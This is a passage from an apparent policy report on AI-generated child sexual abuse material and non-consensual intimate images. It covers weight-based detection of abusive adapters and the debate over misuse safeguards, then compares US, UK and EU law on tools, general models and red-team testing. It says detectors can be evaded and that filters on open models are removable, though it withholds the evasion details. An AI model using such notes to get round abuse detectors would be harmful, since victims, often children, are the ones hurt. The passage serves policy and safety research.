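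Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine the adapter's weights directly, without using the base model. An adapter changes each part of a model by adding a grid of numbers, Δ*W*. In the simplest case, Δ*W* = γ*wa*ᵀ, where *a* determines which inputs trigger the change, *w* is the direction in which the output moves, and γ is the strength. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers *w* whatever the strength, so someone who scales the adapter up or down to disguise it leaves this direction unchanged.

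The institute tested its method only on harmless proxies. The method distinguished adapters trained on faces of children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters unrelated to age. When the researchers hid the subject behind a trigger word, the score fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children. These results show that an adapter's weights can be used to identify what it was trained on, but they do not yet show that the method can recognise CSAM. The researchers found, but did not publish, two moderately effective ways to evade the method.

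Both methods detect a type of content, so they protect adults less well. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a woman contains nothing sexual, but someone can combine it with a model that makes sexual images to produce NCII of her. Mai and colleagues note that current detectors can't determine whether an adapter targets a named person. A platform could check by generating images with the adapter, but this might create sexual images of her.

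Platforms where people post images can also screen them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to hash lists, including one from NCMEC for AI-generated material, and to classifiers for images not yet on any list. Kale and colleagues note that no public benchmark exists for such classifiers.

### Does making misuse harder help?

Critics of new safeguards argue that they come too late, because people already have capable models without safeguards on their computers and can switch to another developer's model if one developer is careful. Stable Diffusion 2.x supports this view as much as it supports filtering. People could have fine-tuned it to make sexual images, but they had little reason to while 1.x was free to download. The counts show that people avoided the filtered model, but they don't establish that people made fewer sexual images. The Civitai models that reappeared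 on Hugging Face also support the critics' view.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that most harm reduction works without stopping everyone. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if a quick search no longer finds the tool. The researchers compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Mai and colleagues cite a similar principle from criminology, that making an offence harder to commit can reduce offending.

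The piracy evidence shows that small obstacles change behaviour even when a determined user can get round them. It is indirect evidence about abusive images, because film fans who can't find a free copy have a legal alternative, unlike someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate. It also concerns how easy something is to find, so it supports removing adapters and nudification apps more than it supports filtering training data. No study has measured whether people made fewer abusive images after Civitai's ban.

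Making models harder to misuse probably does less to prevent CSAM than NCII, because a schoolchild making NCII on impulse is easier to deter than someone seeking CSAM. Creţu and colleagues expect people who seek CSAM to be highly motivated, to share techniques and costs, and to tolerate days of waiting, because generating images may seem less risky to them than obtaining real ones.

The claim that it is too late for safeguards is also weaker for abilities that open models gained recently. The early Stable Diffusion models were all public by 2024, but the IWF did not record a surge in abuse videos until 2025, when developers released several open video models. The older image generators were a poor substitute for these video models, so stronger safeguards on the new models could have slowed the rise.

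## What do the new laws reach, and what do they leave out?

Most of the laws passed in 2025 and 2026 target people who publish abusive images or supply tools built to make them. Among the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, only the EU also has a rule written to cover general-purpose generators, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

### Making the images

American law on synthetic CSAM depends heavily on whether a real child is involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. Earlier rulings had allowed bans on sexual images of children because making them abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. The Court found that neither reason applied to a picture made without a child. It also rejected the government's arguments that such pictures encourage abuse,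 sustain the market for real material, make real cases harder to prosecute, and could help offenders groom children.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans sexual images of invented children if they are obscene. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, which courts identify by a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that obscenity is a judgement about context, not a property of the image, so an automated filter can't determine it.

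A separate provision covers altered photographs of real children, whether or not the resulting images are obscene. Nobody challenged that provision in 2002, and the Court remarked that such images affect the interests of real children. Prosecutors therefore have a stronger legal basis for a case over a nudified picture of a pupil than for one over a picture of a child who doesn't exist.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photorealistic "pseudo-photographs" of children, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers less realistic images, including cartoons.

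The gap is wider for adults. No US federal law makes it a crime to create NCII, although some state laws do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales to create it or to ask someone else to create it. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to punish people who make and then publish manipulated sexual images of someone without consent, but not people who only make them.

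### Possessing images or models

The main recent American case on private possession involves an open model. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user who had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of a child to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, who allegedly made hundreds of images with a modified copy of Stable Diffusion. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. They concede that none of the charged images shows an actual child.

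On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, in the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The judges relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which bars the government from punishing people for keeping obscene material at home. The Supreme Court had made an exception for CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), but its reason was to protect the children abused in making it. The judges found that *Ashcroft* had already rejected all the government's reasons for extending the exception to synthetic images. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court, now that synthetic images can look real.

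The ruling protects only the possession of obscene synthetic images at home, and the other three charges against Anderegg remain. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Eighth Circuit rejected a related challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images, according to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The decisions are compatible because *Stanley* protects possessing obscene material but not acquiring it from someone else. But a person with an open model can produce images at home without acquiring them from anyone. The trial judge let the production charge against Anderegg stand, but the appeal did not test whether that charge is constitutional.

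Merely possessing NCII of an adult is not a federal crime in the United States, and Mai and colleagues list no such offence in England and Wales either.

A person may also possess a model instead of images. US Justice Department guidance treats data that a computer can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, so offenders can't escape the law by changing the file format. It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as such data. Weights mostly hold general patterns, unlike a zip file, which preserves exact copies of pictures. One study that Mai and colleagues cite recovered only 109 near-copies from 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images. Small adapters may retain more of their training pictures, but researchers have studied them much less.

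### Publishing images and taking them down

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The ban took effect immediately. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning altered or AI-made pictures that a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act does not criminalise making or possessing the images, and it puts no duty on developers who release model weights.

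By mid-June 2026, federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York had announced two arrests under the Act, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The Act's other main part applies to websites and apps that publish users' content. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove a reported image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The law firm Orrick notes that platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find the copies, but that nobody has defined the term. Lightly edited copies aren't identical, but the firm still advises platforms to use perceptual hashing, which can detect them.

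Shortly before the deadline, the agency wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty, according to an FTC press release (2026). None of the 15 is mainly a site for sharing AI models. Such a site may well count as a covered platform, since users supply its content, but the removal duty covers intimate images, not the models that produce them.

On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies that run nudification services. In its published template (FTC, 2026), the agency alleges that the recipient gave people no way to request removal of images on its platform, but not that making such images is itself a violation. On that theory, a nudification service could comply by adding a removal process and still sell its product. The agency also cites its general power over unfair business practices, which might support a broader case. The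 letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law.

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the 48-hour deadline encourages false claims. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves a reported image up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no formal right of appeal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. Someone could therefore use false requests to suppress satire, journalism or consensual pornography.

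Supporters reply that an image can spread too widely to be recovered while a platform decides whether to remove it. A valid request also needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual. These requirements probably deter some false anonymous requests, but they do little to help a moderator check whether someone consented. The FTC's notices on the Act contain no figures on false requests or mistaken removals, so it is unknown how common they are.

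Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take proportionate measures against CSAM and NCII and to remove such material promptly once they know about it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the 2026 legislation also lets courts order offenders to delete intimate images and creates a power to set up a register of such images for internet companies.

### Supplying a tool

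Until 2026, British law banned AI-made CSAM but not the specialised models that offenders used to make it. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page that linked to models made to imitate 128 named victims of child abuse. The Act creates separate offences for tools that make CSAM and tools that make intimate images of adults.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying something "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so an adapter file can qualify. As of late August 2026, the government had not yet brought the offence into force.

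The adult offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since 29 June. It covers making, adapting and supplying a generator of intimate images, but not possessing one, and carries up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the generator to create such images, so a developer can't avoid liability just by denying that purpose. But developers have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent.

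Under both offences, a site that stores a user's file is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. The offences therefore do not require the site to screen every upload, but it can become liable if it ignores a credible report that establishes what a file is. Directors who consent to an offence by their company can also be prosecuted.

The United States has no comparable federal offence. Mai and colleagues compare three state laws that cover tools, including those in Texas and Tennessee. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the *sole intent* of producing CSAM or certain sexual deepfakes, so a defendant whose system has another genuine use could argue that the law doesn't apply. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute tools *designed* to create CSAM.

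Minnesota's law applies to services based on what they do, regardless of why they were built. It bars people who control a website, program or other service from letting users nudify an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising such a service. Services that require the user to have substantial technical or artistic skill are exempt. The exemption probably covers much professional editing software, but it is less clear whether it covers an open model that takes skill to install and almost none to use.

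As of November 2026, Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution in Britain or the United States for supplying a generator. The first cases may depend on adverts, file names and saved prompts, because technical methods for judging what a model was built for are still immature.

### Releasing a general model

The EU's ban amends its AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers drafted the ban in the months after users made sexualised images of women with Grok. The European Parliament approved the amending law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* lists the ban as applicable from 2 December. Breaches of the AI Act's prohibitions carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

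The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans providers from marketing AI systems intended to generate CSAM or realistic NCII. It also bans them from marketing systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The ban therefore does not cover a system that could foreseeably produce this material if its provider has taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

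The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, list precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to complaints. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that don't involve significant modification. By that standard, a removable filter is a weak precaution for an open model. If someone circumvents the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases. For published weights, this presumably means improving later versions and withdrawing the official download.

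The AI Act's prohibitions apply to open-source systems, even though many of these are exempt from its other rules. But weights alone may not count as an "AI system". The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which normally adds something like a user interface. A developer who publishes weights with a ready-to-run program has probably released a system, while one who publishes only the weights can argue that they haven't. The European Commission's original guidelines on prohibited practices, from February 2025, don't address this because they predate the new ban.

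The ban on using a system to make such material applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Prosecuting someone who makes such images at home therefore still depends on national criminal law.

### Testing a model lawfully

A rule that demands effective safeguards is hard for developers to follow if testing those safeguards is a crime. A memorandum to the UK Parliament explains that without testing, developers can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix works. The British government first planned to authorise tests only for investigating CSAM generators. It later announced a broader testing exemption that also covers extreme pornography and NCII, in a ministerial letter (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

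The exemption lets ministers authorise particular organisations to run tests that would otherwise be illegal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the offences the exemption can cover, which include making indecent images of children and possessing a CSAM generator. The new offence of making an intimate-image generator isn't on the list, though ministers can add to it. A tester who fine-tunes a model to see how easily it learns to make NCII may therefore have to rely on that offence's own reasonable-steps defence. As of November, the exemption was not yet operational.

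The United States has no equivalent. If an American developer prompts its model for abuse images and the model generates one, the developer may have produced an illegal image. The *Anderegg* ruling helps little because it protects possession at home but leaves the production charge in place. A realistic fine-tuning test is even riskier because it could require real abuse images. Developers therefore use proxies.

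The EU ban allows testing where national law already permits it. Its recitals mention red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the regulation does not itself make such tests lawful in every member state.

### Three products under three sets of rules

The table shows how the new laws would treat three hypothetical products supplied to the public: a nudification app sold by a company, an adapter specialised for CSAM uploaded by a user, and a general image model published by a developer after only weak data filtering.

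| Product | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | No federal ban on the tool; Minnesota bans the service | Crime to make or supply | Banned unless it reliably secures consent |
| CSAM adapter | No specific federal ban; Tennessee bans such tools | Crime to make, supply or possess once the offence is in force | Unsettled |
| General base model | No federal duty to add safeguards | Probably lawful, but untested | Unsettled; depends on safeguards and ease of misuse |

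The app is the easiest case because its marketing makes its purpose clear. Even in the United States, its operator must remove reported images if the app also publishes them.

An adapter does nothing without a base model, so it may not count as an AI system by itself under the EU's AI Act. Placing a system on the market, as the Act uses the term, also involves commercial activity, which may leave out a hobbyist who shares an adapter for free. In the United States, prosecutors who can't charge someone for the adapter may still be able to charge them with possessing the abuse images used to train it.

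An adapter trained only on a real woman's ordinary photographs is an even harder case because it also has harmless uses. A British court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would see it as a tool for making intimate images, based on circumstances such as how the uploader described it.

The Home Office's factsheet says the British CSAM offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording of the offence supports this for a general-purpose base model, but the factsheet doesn't bind courts or discuss the adult offence.

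Whether a model breaks the EU ban depends mainly on what users must do to make NCII with it. If the model produces realistic NCII in response to an ordinary request, its developer has probably broken the ban unless it had adequate safeguards. If users must first fine-tune the model on hundreds of images, the developer can argue that this is a significant technical modification. A model that makes NCII only after a user loads a ready-made adapter falls between these cases, because loading the adapter changes the model's weights substantially but takes little effort. The regulation does not define "significant", and a court could reasonably consider either the technical change or the user's effort.

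The law firm Cooley notes that the EU ban has no exemption for systems already on the market. That puts pressure on companies that still offer downloads of models released before December, but it is less clear what the law can require of a developer that stopped distributing its model years ago.
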